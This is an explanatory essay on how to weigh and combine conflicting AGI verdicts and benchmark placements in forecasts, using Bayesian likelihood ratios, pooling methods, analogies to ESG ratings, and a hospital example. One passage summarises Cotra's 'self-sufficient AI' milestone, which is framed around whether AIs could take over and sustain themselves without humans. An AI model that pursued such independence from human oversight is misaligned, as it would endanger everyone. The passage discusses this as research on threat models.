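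Another option is to ask an AI to estimate the likelihood ratio. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. We don't yet know whether they are as good at conditional questions, and both probabilities in a likelihood ratio are conditional. One of them, for example, is the probability of an "Expert" placement given that the model can do the paperwork. An AI's estimate is probably worth having, but its record on elections doesn't show how accurate that estimate is.

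When there is no good record, trying several ratios is more honest than choosing one. With a prior of 30%, a ratio of 1.2 raises the forecast to 34% and a ratio of 3 raises it to 56%.

### Evidence the forecaster has already used

The most important correction is for evidence the forecaster has already counted. Suppose a scheme calculates its level from twelve public benchmark scores, and the hospital has already raised its forecast from 30% to 46% because of all twelve. The scheme then places the model at "Expert". Anyone with the scores and the scheme's rules could have worked that out, so the announcement was certain whether or not the model can do the paperwork. Its likelihood ratio is 1, and the forecast should stay at 46%. If the hospital doubled the odds again, it would reach 63% by counting the same scores twice.

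Double counting is harder to notice when the prior already includes the evidence. A forecaster might take a starting probability from a prediction market in December 2026 and then raise it because of GPT-6 Astra's results from September. But traders had three months to react, so the market price probably already reflects those results. A placement should change a prior only if the prior is older than the placement.

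A level gives new information to someone who has read only three of the twelve scores, because it is evidence about the other nine. Once they have used all twelve, it can add something only if the rater saw unpublished evidence or understood the public evidence better than they did.

The rater may have unpublished evidence, perhaps from a month of private access to the model. In that case, the hospital needs new estimates of how often, among models with these same public scores, this rater would award Expert if the claim is true and how often if it is false. If the estimates are 60% and 40%, the ratio is 1.5 and the forecast rises from 46% to about 56%.

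Better judgment is harder to establish, but it can matter. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits to misreading public scores in early 2025. Todd came to see a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark, which looks tiny, as the same size of step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Both rises roughly double the odds of a right answer, while a rise from 10% to 12% increases them by less than a quarter. A rater who already understood this could have improved Todd's forecasts without any private data. The evidence that a rater has such judgment is a record of good forecasts, and a rater without such a record deserves a ratio close to 1.

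### Verdicts that appear when they suit the announcer

Forecasters usually hear about a placement because someone chose to publicize it. They have learned that a company announced a level, so the two probabilities have to be the probabilities of that announcement.

Suppose a company can have its model rated under several schemes and will publicize whichever rating comes out as "Expert". Each scheme has the same 80% and 40% chances as before, and their errors are independent.

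| Schemes to choose from | Chance of an announcement if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Forecast, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 2.0 | 46% |
| 3 | 99% | 78% | 1.27 | 35% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 92% | 1.08 | 32% |

With five schemes to choose from, the company will nearly always have something to announce, so the announcement should hardly move a forecast. Real schemes tend to agree more than independent ones would, so in practice having a choice of schemes would weaken the evidence less.

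Jensen Huang's announcement is near the bottom of this table because it came without a definition, so any standard could have been used to support it. Skeptics can also choose a standard that suits their conclusion. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Gary Marcus helped develop one definition of AGI and then argued from the ten tasks in the Marcus and Brundage test, several of which seem closer to superintelligence. That test predates Astra, but a skeptic with two standards can still use whichever one the system fails.

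An AGI announcement is also stronger evidence when such announcements are rare. The forecasting website Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that it was AGI, and the answer was no. In late October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 1% chance that any major laboratory would claim AGI that year. OpenAI does not claim AGI at every launch, so Greg Brockman's remarks about Astra are more informative than they would be if it did, though they could still reflect a change in what OpenAI stood to gain.

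Silence is also evidence, though weaker. Suppose there is one scheme, and the company has the model rated half the time and publishes only good results. The probability of silence is then 60% if the claim is true and 80% if it is false, so the hospital should lower its probability for the claim from 30% to about 24%. If the company had instead promised to take the test and publish whatever happened, silence after the deadline would be much stronger evidence against the claim, and a pass would get its full ratio of 2.

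### What Metaculus's two AGI questions ask

A forecast also depends on what counts as the event. Metaculus has two well-known questions about AGI. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, set the easier one. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces its original criteria. The prediction market Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* copies an older wording of the harder one. In both, a single system has to do four things:

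| "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a large set of exam-style questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
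| Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT's mathematics section, working from images of the pages | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Put together a detailed model car from written instructions, using a robot body |

The easier question originally allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, but the 2026 wording has no such limit. Changes like this can move the forecast without any news about AI.

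A "confident credible statement" by the developers is enough to settle either question, so a company's reasons for making or withholding one can affect the answer. If people dispute the easier question, its author and two AI experts the author chooses decide by majority vote.

Neither list closely matches what most people mean by AGI. The tasks are short, so a system could pass all of them and still be useless after a week in an office. Other systems might be very capable and still not meet the criteria. A chatbot that refuses to discuss chemical weapons reveals that it is an AI in a Turing test, and companies have little commercial reason to train one that passes for human. An AI that could do all office work but couldn't control a robot would not resolve the harder question.

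How much a placement should count depends on these details. A high ARC-AGI-3 score is decent evidence about *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player also has to explore an unfamiliar world, but poor evidence about the model car. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of meeting the harder question's car criterion and a 95% chance of meeting each of the other three. If these are independent, its chance of meeting all four is about 17%. An excellent result that raised one of the 95% chances to 99% would raise the total only to about 18%.

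The medians have moved around a good deal:

| Listing | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The October 2026 figures are probably out of date. They are identical to those in a copy from 26 July, before Astra came out, and such a volatile forecast would probably have moved since then. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by 23 September 2026. If no system had qualified by then, forecasters should have removed that 25%, which would push the median later, to between September 2027 and November 2029. The news since July presumably pushes it earlier. The current median has to be checked on the live question.

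Even so, the three-year gap between the two medians is informative. Both come from the same website at the same time, so most of the gap is probably due to their different criteria.

A larger gap appears in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert expected a majority of the panel to agree by 2050 that such a system existed. But that date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave only an 80% chance. Allowing for this, the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not falls between 2050 and 2065. The panel and Metaculus's users are different people, so the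 twenty-year difference can't be attributed entirely to the criteria.

Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), discusses the *State of AI Report 2026*, whose last prediction is "AGI 2027", with no definition. The report has a good habit of grading its own predictions, and it requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. Of its previous ten predictions, two were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses. It is hard to see how the report could grade "AGI 2027" without a definition.

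### Cotra's case for better milestones

Ajeya Cotra of METR tries to avoid the term "AGI". *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) responds to a claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition of AGI. She disagreed, because the model couldn't do some useful things that people can, such as run a vending machine at a profit. But she didn't find the argument very interesting. Phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" mean such different things to different people that two forecasters can agree on the words and expect completely different futures.

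Her alternative, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, is a self-sufficient AI population, one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. That would mean running the power plants, repairing the buildings and eventually making the chips. She thought AIs would more likely than not reach this point within ten years. She chose the milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would not survive either. A forecaster interested in accounting jobs would need a different milestone.

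In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra considers that milestone nearly imminent, while her co-author, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, thinks it might never happen. They could easily have missed this disagreement if they had only discussed whether AGI was close.

In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast. She therefore splits automation into three stages. At "adequacy", a field can make some progress without humans. Agriculture is nowhere near this stage. Tractors have made farming vastly more productive, but without human labor its output would fall to zero. At "parity", losing the AIs would hurt more than losing the humans. At "supremacy", output would rise if the humans left. Applying these stages to AI research and to AI production (everything from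 chip factories to power plants) gives six milestones. She expected adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year.

The milestones are clear, but most would be hard to check. Cotra says it won't be easy to tell when AI research reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it. She also expects a period when nobody is sure whether the few remaining humans are essential. Her milestones are excellent for finding out what people believe, but a forecasting question needs an outcome that a referee can observe, such as the result of a trial in which one team works without humans for a month.

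### What Todd's scoring adds

Forecasts of named measures are easier to grade. In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
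| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd's own median forecast for revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may also turn out too high.

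Several of the misses happened because progress stayed on a faster trend that began in 2024, though many people expected it to slow down again. Because they share a cause, they are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, and they don't mean that everyone should now add a fixed amount to every forecast.

Todd's results also show that likelihood ratios can be wrong in practice. Todd had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and producing new mathematics. A high FrontierMath score therefore seemed quite likely even for an AI that couldn't make discoveries, which gave the score a low likelihood ratio for the claim that an AI could make them. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, by December 2027. OpenAI published an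 AI-generated proof for one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026. The median researcher in a December 2024 survey had expected this in about 2054.

Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. Benchmark scores rose sharply without those effects, so a high score is fairly probable even when a claim about jobs is false. Its likelihood ratio for such a claim should therefore be modest. The same FrontierMath result could justify a big change in a forecast about new theorems but a small one in a forecast about hiring accountants.

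### Writing a question that survives disagreement

People who disagree about AGI can still agree on the answer to a forecasting question if it names the scheme, its version, the harness, the scorer and a fallback. Here is an example:

*Will ARC Prize publish a score of at least 95% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games, by 30 June 2027, for any model in its standard harness? The games and harness are the versions in use on 1 December 2026. If ARC Prize has stopped testing or changed either one, a laboratory named here in advance will run the old versions by 31 August. If it can't, the question is void.*

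Somebody who thinks ARC-AGI-3 has nothing to do with AGI could accept this question as easily as ARC Prize could. The question must specify the harness because ARC Prize scored Astra at both 62.7% and 99.9%, depending on the harness, so there could otherwise be two right answers. A developer's statement doesn't count, which gives companies one less way to announce results selectively, though they can still choose which models to submit.

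Even a question that names a scheme can leave details unclear. *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses the ten-domain score with a cutoff of 95%, although Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as 100%. It later needed a clarification that "by" a year means before that year starts. Questions based on this scheme also need to name a scorer, because testers choose their own tests.

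The fallback matters because questions often stay open after the people who run them have stopped managing them. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* mentions an author who planned to settle up to 40 overdue AI questions within a few weeks, but this hadn't happened eighteen months later.

The fallback also changes the forecast. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of reaching the score, and there is an independent 20% chance that nobody will be available to test it. The forecast should be 60% if a missing test voids the question, but 48% if it counts as "no". A reader could mistake the lower forecast for pessimism about AI.

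The hospital still wants to know about its paperwork, so it should write a second question about the trial and ask forecasters to answer it twice, once assuming the model reaches the level and once assuming it doesn't. If they say 46% and 12.5%, they are giving the level the same weight as in the example at the start. If they say 31% and 29%, they think the level hardly matters for discharge paperwork, and the hospital doesn't need to follow the scheme.

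## Combining placements that disagree

Someone with two placements of the same system has to decide whether to combine them before deciding how. If two kitchen scales give slightly different weights for a bag of flour, the average is probably better than either reading, because both scales measure the same thing and some of their errors cancel. Averaging a weight with a temperature would make no sense, but a baker can use both to judge whether a loaf is done, because each is evidence about the same claim.

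If two AGI schemes are noisy measures of the same construct, readers can put their scores on a common scale and average them. If the schemes measure different constructs, readers should keep the scores separate and weight each placement by its relevance to the claim they are assessing. An irrelevant placement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the claim's probability.

The verdicts on GPT-6 Astra are an example of placements that should not be combined. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, who thinks OpenAI has reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. The research firm Forrester called Astra "competent AGI", the first of four stages it defined in August 2025, while ARC Prize was unwilling to call it AGI. These verdicts shouldn't be counted as two votes to one, because Forrester's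 first stage only requires a system to work within a specific domain under close supervision, far less than ARC Prize's definition does. Both organizations could be right about Astra, so there is no middle position to find between them.

Some researchers doubt that AGI verdicts can be judged yet. Information Age, a magazine of the Australian Computer Society, quotes one researcher who rejects the claim about Astra because AGI has "no sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct". That is a good reason not to average AGI verdicts, but it matters less to someone who uses them as evidence for a claim with its own clear test, such as a month-long hospital trial.

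### Multiplying likelihood ratios

The hospital in the earlier example first put the chance that a model could handle its discharge paperwork at 30%, then raised it to 46% after an "Expert" placement with a likelihood ratio of 2. The model then falls short of the expert level in a rival scheme. The hospital thinks a model that could do the job would miss the rival's level 50% of the time, and a model that couldn't would miss it 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio for the second placement is therefore 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. As before, the hospital's numbers are invented.

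odds after both placements = 0.43 × 2 × 0.56 = 0.48

The forecast drops to about 32%. A ratio of 0.5 would have canceled the first placement exactly and returned the forecast to 30%.

This calculation assumes that the two schemes make independent errors. Suppose instead that the rival scheme is a stricter version of the first, so every model that reaches its level also gets "Expert". Of the models that can do the job, 80% get "Expert" and 50% also reach the rival's level, so 30% get the mixed result the hospital saw. Of the models that can't, 40% get "Expert" and 10% also reach the rival's level, so 30% again get the mixed result. Because this result is equally likely whether or not a model can do the job, the forecast should be 30%, the same as it would be without either placement.

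Dependence changed the forecast by only two points there, but it matters much more when placements agree. Three "Expert" verdicts with a ratio of 2 each would raise the forecast from 30% to 77% if they were independent. If the second and third repeat the first, the forecast should stay at the 46% reached after the first.

To multiply ratios, a forecaster needs two probabilities for each placement and some idea of how often the schemes are wrong together. Published AGI schemes include neither, so the forecaster has to estimate both.

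### Averaging probabilities

Another approach is to average the forecasts that each placement would justify by itself. The hospital would get 46% from the first scheme and 19% from the rival scheme.

A linear pool takes a weighted average of the probabilities. A logarithmic pool takes a weighted average of the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back to a probability. The table uses equal weights.

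| Method | One "Expert", one "not reached" | Three "Expert" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the ratios | 32% | 77% |
| Linear pool | 33% | 46% |
| Logarithmic pool | 31% | 46% |

The methods differ by 31 points when the placements agree, but hardly at all when they conflict. An average can't be more confident than the most confident forecast in it, even when the forecasts agree.

The logarithmic pool also gives extreme forecasts more influence than the linear pool does. If one scheme implies 50% and another 0.1%, the linear pool gives about 25% and the logarithmic pool about 3%. The logarithmic pool is better if the 0.1% is well supported, and worse if it is just overconfident.

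Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, gives a rule that includes both multiplying and logarithmic averaging as special cases. Each expert's forecast moves the log odds away from the prior. With k equally good, well-calibrated experts, the decision maker multiplies each move by 1 / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) and adds the results, where ρ is the correlation between the experts' forecasts among cases with the same outcome. Every move counts in full when ρ is 0, and the result is the logarithmic average when ρ is 1. Suppose a claim starts at 50% and two experts put it at 70% and 80%. The combined forecast should be about 76% if ρ is 0.95 but about 90% if the experts are independent, which is higher than either forecast because each expert has evidence that the other lacks.

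When multiplying the odds of finished forecasts, it is easy to forget to adjust for the prior. Suppose two independent schemes each raise the hospital's forecast from 30% to 46%. Multiplying the odds gives 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.73, or 42%, which is lower than either forecast alone. Both forecasts already include the 30% prior, so multiplying them counts it twice. Dividing once by the prior odds gives the right answer, 63%. Kahn notes that descriptions of the method often leave out this correction.

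Kahn also compared the methods on simulated forecasts from ten experts. Treating the experts as independent worked as well as any other method when they were independent, but its accuracy fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts rose. Simple averages did worse than Kahn's rule at low correlations but matched it by a correlation of 0.5. Someone who suspects that several AGI schemes share most of their errors can therefore use an average without losing much accuracy.

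Pooling requires a probability from each source for the same claim. Forecasters supply these, but AGI schemes supply levels and percentages, which the user must convert to probabilities. Weighting some schemes more than others also requires a record of which schemes have been right, and no such record exists.

### How many placements there really are

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. The limits on that number are "remarkably low".

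In the simplest case, k schemes estimate the same quantity. Each has an error variance of v, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of v × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k. The average of n independent estimates would have an error variance of v / n. Setting these equal gives:

effective number of placements = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kahn's rule gives the same expression for forecasts in log odds, so the hospital can use that expression to decide how many times to multiply by 2. The expression is only approximate for pass-or-fail verdicts.

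| Error correlation | Effective number of five placements | Most that any number could be worth | Forecast after five "Expert" verdicts, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | No limit | 93% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 5 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 | 58% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 49% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 46% |

At a correlation of 0.8, a hundred more schemes would add less information than one independent trial.

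It is tempting to take ρ from a table of correlations between scores, but the formula needs the correlation between errors. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024), which builds on Clemen and Winkler's model, defines it that way. Scores can correlate because the schemes make the same mistakes or because they are all correctly tracking real differences between systems. If t is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences, then:

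correlation between scores = t + (1 − t) × correlation between errors

Suppose five schemes' scores correlate at 0.8, and let t be the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between systems. If t is 0.8, the schemes' errors are independent, and the schemes count as five independent measurements. If t is 0.5, the errors correlate at 0.6, and the schemes count as about 1.5. We can't tell which value of t is right from the scores alone. So Zhu's average correlation of 0.79 between twelve benchmarks doesn't mean that they count as only about 1.2 independent measurements.

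What counts as an error also depends on the claim. Two schemes could both measure mathematics perfectly, but if their placements are used as evidence about paperwork, both will make the same error of overrating a model that is excellent at mathematics and very bad at paperwork.

To estimate this correlation, the hospital would have to look separately at models that passed its trial and models that failed, and check whether the schemes tended to misjudge the same ones. This would require many models. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) proves that if experts' signals can be correlated in any way, learning the best way to combine them can take exponentially many past cases. Five schemes with six levels each can produce 7,776 combinations of verdicts, most of which would never have occurred before. If the experts are independent once the outcome is known, the number of cases required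 need not grow with the number of experts.

With so little data, listing what each placement is based on may be more useful than guessing ρ. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information. Suppose three schemes use the same public benchmarks, which have a likelihood ratio of 1.6, and each also runs a private test with a ratio of 1.25. Each "Expert" verdict then has a ratio of 1.6 × 1.25 = 2. The three verdicts together have a ratio of 1.6 × 1.25³, or about 3.1, because the public benchmarks count only once. This raises a forecast of 30% to 57%.

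The verdicts on Astra rest partly on the same evidence. Forrester's case relies heavily on ARC-AGI-3, the test that ARC Prize was discussing and that Brockman announced was "now saturated". Forrester credits Astra with building tools because it wrote its own software libraries while playing. ARC Prize reports that behavior from yet another harness, PRO-LONG, where the model could run code. Treating the ARC-AGI-3 scores and Forrester's verdict as separate evidence would count much of it twice.

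Asking many AI models to judge a system has the same problem. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. If the advisers are independent, all 14 are wrong about once in twenty million cases. If the variables that determine whether each adviser is right have a correlation of 0.2, this happens about once in 2,000 cases, and at 0.5 it happens about once in 66. The user can't identify these cases from the unanimous verdict alone.

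### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Nobody has a list of which systems are really AGI, so it may seem impossible to learn how often each scheme is wrong. Doctors face a similar problem when several of them examine a patient and record different things. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates even when the true answer is unavailable. Applied to AGI schemes, the method would work like this:

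1. Guess which systems meet the standard, for example by taking the majority verdict on each.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate how often each scheme passes systems that meet the standard and systems that don't.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each system meets the standard.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Toloka, a data-labeling company, uses the same alternating steps in software that combines answers from many workers. Suppose that at step 3, half the systems meet the standard, and one system has two passes with a ratio of 2 each and a fail with a ratio of 0.56. Its odds of meeting the standard are 1 × 2 × 2 × 0.56, or about 2.2, which is a 69% chance. In the next round, it counts as 0.69 of a system that meets the standard and 0.31 of one that doesn't.

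For pass-or-fail verdicts, the basic method needs at least three schemes. With two, it would have to estimate five numbers (two rates for each scheme, plus the share of systems that meet the standard) from the four possible pairs of verdicts, which give only three independent frequencies. With three schemes, there are seven numbers to estimate and seven independent frequencies. The method also needs many systems that all the schemes have rated, probably dozens at least, and AGI schemes don't yet have that many in common.

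The method's main weakness is that it normally assumes the schemes' errors are independent, and more data wouldn't fix this. Suppose one scheme secretly copies another, and a third works independently. The data will fit perfectly if the first two are always right and the third is wrong whenever it disagrees with them, so the algorithm can rate both theKopied scheme and its copy as perfectly accurate. Even when the errors are independent, the "truth" it finds is whatever best explains the schemes' agreement. That might be general ability or how new a model is, and the hospital would still have to find out how it relates to paperwork.

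### One scale with different cut scores

When schemes differ mainly in their cut scores, a latent-scale model can combine their placements. The model assumes that each system has a single unobserved ability, which each scheme measures with some error. The scheme then assigns the highest level whose cut score the measurement reaches. Software finds the abilities, cut scores and error sizes that make the published placements most probable.

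Suppose the threshold for "AGI" is 60 in one scheme and 80 in another, and both have a standard error of 6 points. A system that passes the first and fails the second probably has an ability between 60 and 80. Both verdicts are correct, and together they locate the system better than either does alone. If the errors are independent, a system should rarely fail the easier scheme and pass the harder one. Even at an ability of 70, where this result is most likely, it should happen only about once in 440 cases. Several such results would be strong evidence that the schemes don't share a scale, or that their errors are much larger than assumed.

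Fitting this model, like any comparison of cut scores, requires systems near the boundary that both schemes have rated. Scores are better than labels because they show how far a system was from the cut. The Epoch Capabilities Index is built similarly, but from benchmark scores, which are far more plentiful than AGI placements. The hospital would also need results from actual trials to learn what an ability of 70 means for its paperwork.

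### When the dispute is about which definition governs

People can agree about everything a system does and still not know whether it will officially count as AGI. With the undefined prediction "AGI 2027", for example, a forecaster has to guess how the graders will interpret it. The chance of a "yes" is a weighted sum:

chance of "yes" = sum of (chance that a definition governs × chance that a system meets it)

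Here is an invented example with three definitions:

| Definition | Chance that it governs | Chance that a system meets it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| C | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Total | 100% | | 18% |

If a system then clearly met definition A and nothing else changed, the total would rise to 63%. If the graders announced that they would use definition C, the total would fall to 5%, even without any news about AI.

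The arithmetic is the same as for a linear pool, but each weight is the probability that a particular rule will apply, rather than a measure of trust in a source. The evidence for that probability comes from the graders' instructions and past decisions. AGI schemes can help with the third column but not with the second. The method doesn't help with the hospital's main question, because a model's ability to do the paperwork doesn't depend on which definition of AGI is adopted.

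### What ESG ratings can teach

Investors have dealt with conflicting ratings for much longer than AI forecasters have. Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings score companies on matters such as pollution, labor practices and executive pay. As with AGI, the raters don't agree on how to define what they rate.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ESG ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014. Correlations between agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. A company in one agency's top tenth could be below average in another's ratings. Credit ratings, which have a clearer target in the probability of default, correlate at about 0.99.

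Berg and colleagues divided the disagreement into three parts. Scope is what a rater includes, so one agency might count lobbying while another ignores it. Measurement is how a rater judges each included item, so one agency might judge labor practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. Weight is how much each item counts toward the total.

To separate scope, measurement and weight, the study sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much weight each agency gave each category. The estimated formulas explained 79% to 99% of the variation in the original ratings. For each pair of agencies, the study counted differences from categories that only one agency used as scope, differences in shared categories under identical weights as measurement, and the rest as weight.

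On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%, but the shares varied between pairs of agencies. KLD and MSCI belonged to the same company and probably used similar data, so scope accounted for 81% of their disagreement and measurement for only 17%. Agencies' scores correlated at only 0.59 even on a fact as simple as whether a company's chief executive and chair were different people.

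Weight's share stayed small when Berg and colleagues changed their methods. The ranking of measurement above scope is less certain, because an alternative calculation made the two equally important.

They also found a "rater effect", where a company that scored well in one category tended to score well in the same agency's other categories. This explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. Analysts who specialize in particular companies may let their general impression of a company affect every score they give it. An evaluator who is very impressed by an AI system could do the same, and ten domain scores from that person would then provide less information than ten independent scores.

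Disagreements between AGI schemes may have a different mix of causes from disagreements between ESG ratings. Reweighting would do little to reconcile ESG ratings, but Fourati's stricter averaging rule cut GPT-5's total by more than half without changing any domain score.

### The same split for two AGI schemes

Hendrycks et al. and Burnell et al. each divide intelligence into ten parts, but the two lists only partly overlap. By my rough matching of names, both cover perception, memory and learning, reasoning, and producing language. Only Hendrycks et al. score general knowledge, mathematics and speed separately, and only Burnell et al. do so for attention, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition.

 

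Some of these differences may be only in how the two schemes label abilities. For example, a test of inferring what one person believes about another's plans could count as reasoning in one scheme and social cognition in the other.

The schemes also measure the parts they share differently, because only Burnell and colleagues compare the system with a sample of people. They report a profile without a total, so anyone who wants to compare totals has to choose the weights themselves.

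Suppose someone gives Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties equal weights and applies both schemes to a new system. The scores in this table are invented and show how far the system is above or below the average of comparable systems.

| Part | Weight, Hendrycks and colleagues | Weight, Burnell and colleagues | Score, Hendrycks and colleagues | Score, Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
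| Perception | 20% | 10% | +10 | 0 |
| Memory and learning | 30% | 20% | −20 | −40 |
| Reasoning | 10% | 10% | +20 | +10 |
| Language | 10% | 10% | +10 | 0 |
| Parts in only one scheme | 30% | 50% | +30 | −10 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | +8 | −12 |

The totals are 20 points apart. The parts found in only one scheme contribute +9 to the first total and −5 to the second, so scope accounts for 14 points. If both schemes use the average of their weights on the four shared parts, differences in measurement account for 8.5 points. That leaves −2.5 points for weight. This figure is negative because Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme gives more weight to memory, where this system is weak, which brings the totals slightly closer together. Berg and colleagues also found negative shares for some pairs of ESG agencies.

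Each part of the gap calls for a different response. More testing with the same harness and human sample could reduce the 8.5 points from measurement, but not the 14 points from scope, because the schemes would still test different abilities. A user can address the part from weighting by ignoring both schemes' weights and choosing weights that suit the job.

By contrast, the whole gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores comes from measurement, because only the harness differed.

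Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG ratings are noisy but still contain useful information, especially about stock returns. They oppose making all agencies use one standard, because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate. Agreement between AGI schemes would likewise be weak evidence that a placement is correct if they had all adopted the same flawed test.

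### Why a majority vote can mislead

A majority vote ignores how strong each piece of evidence is. Suppose two schemes pass a model, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and a third fails it with a ratio of 0.2. The model passes by two votes to one, but if the schemes are independent, the hospital's forecast should fall from 30% to about 11%. A vote also counts copies of a scheme separately, so anyone who wanted a particular result could publish several versions of a favorable scheme.

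Even when judges are equally good and independent, their majority views can be inconsistent. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a court with three judges, where the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge thinks the contract was valid but unbroken. Another thinks it was invalid, but that the defendant's behavior would have broken it. The third thinks it was both valid and broken. Two judges therefore think the contract was valid, and two think the defendant's behavior was a breach, but only one thinks the defendant is liable. The court would find the defendant liable if it voted on the two issues separately, but not if it voted directly on liability. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

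It can be worse with three conditions. Suppose three schemes agree that an AGI must be broad, work without supervision and keep learning, but they test these abilities differently:

| | Broad enough? | Works unsupervised? | Keeps learning? | AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Scheme B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scheme C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

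A committee that voted on each condition separately would declare the system AGI, even though it isn't AGI under any of the schemes. If the committee voted on the conclusion instead, it would decide "not AGI" but would struggle to name the condition that the system had failed.

List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can always turn individually consistent judgments into a consistent group judgment if it must accept any consistent set of views, treat all the judges equally and decide every issue by the same rule. A group has to give something up, for example by letting the votes on the conditions settle the conclusion, or by keeping the majority's conclusion and overruling the majority on one of the conditions.

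Averaging probabilities avoids the contradiction, as long as each scheme gives a probability for the conclusion as well as for the conditions. If every answer in the table is a probability of 0% or 100%, the averages are 67% for each condition and 0% for all three together. Those figures are consistent because at least one condition fails under every scheme. But someone who saw only the averages for the three conditions might multiply them and report a 30% chance of AGI, even though the probability is zero under every scheme.

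## Setting a regulatory trigger

A regulator who has a probability still has to decide what to do with it. Suppose the choice is whether to make the developer of a new AI system pay for outside testing before release. Imposing the duty on a harmless system is a false alarm, and failing to impose it on a dangerous one is a miss. If p is the probability that the system is dangerous, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Acting is therefore cheaper when:

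p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

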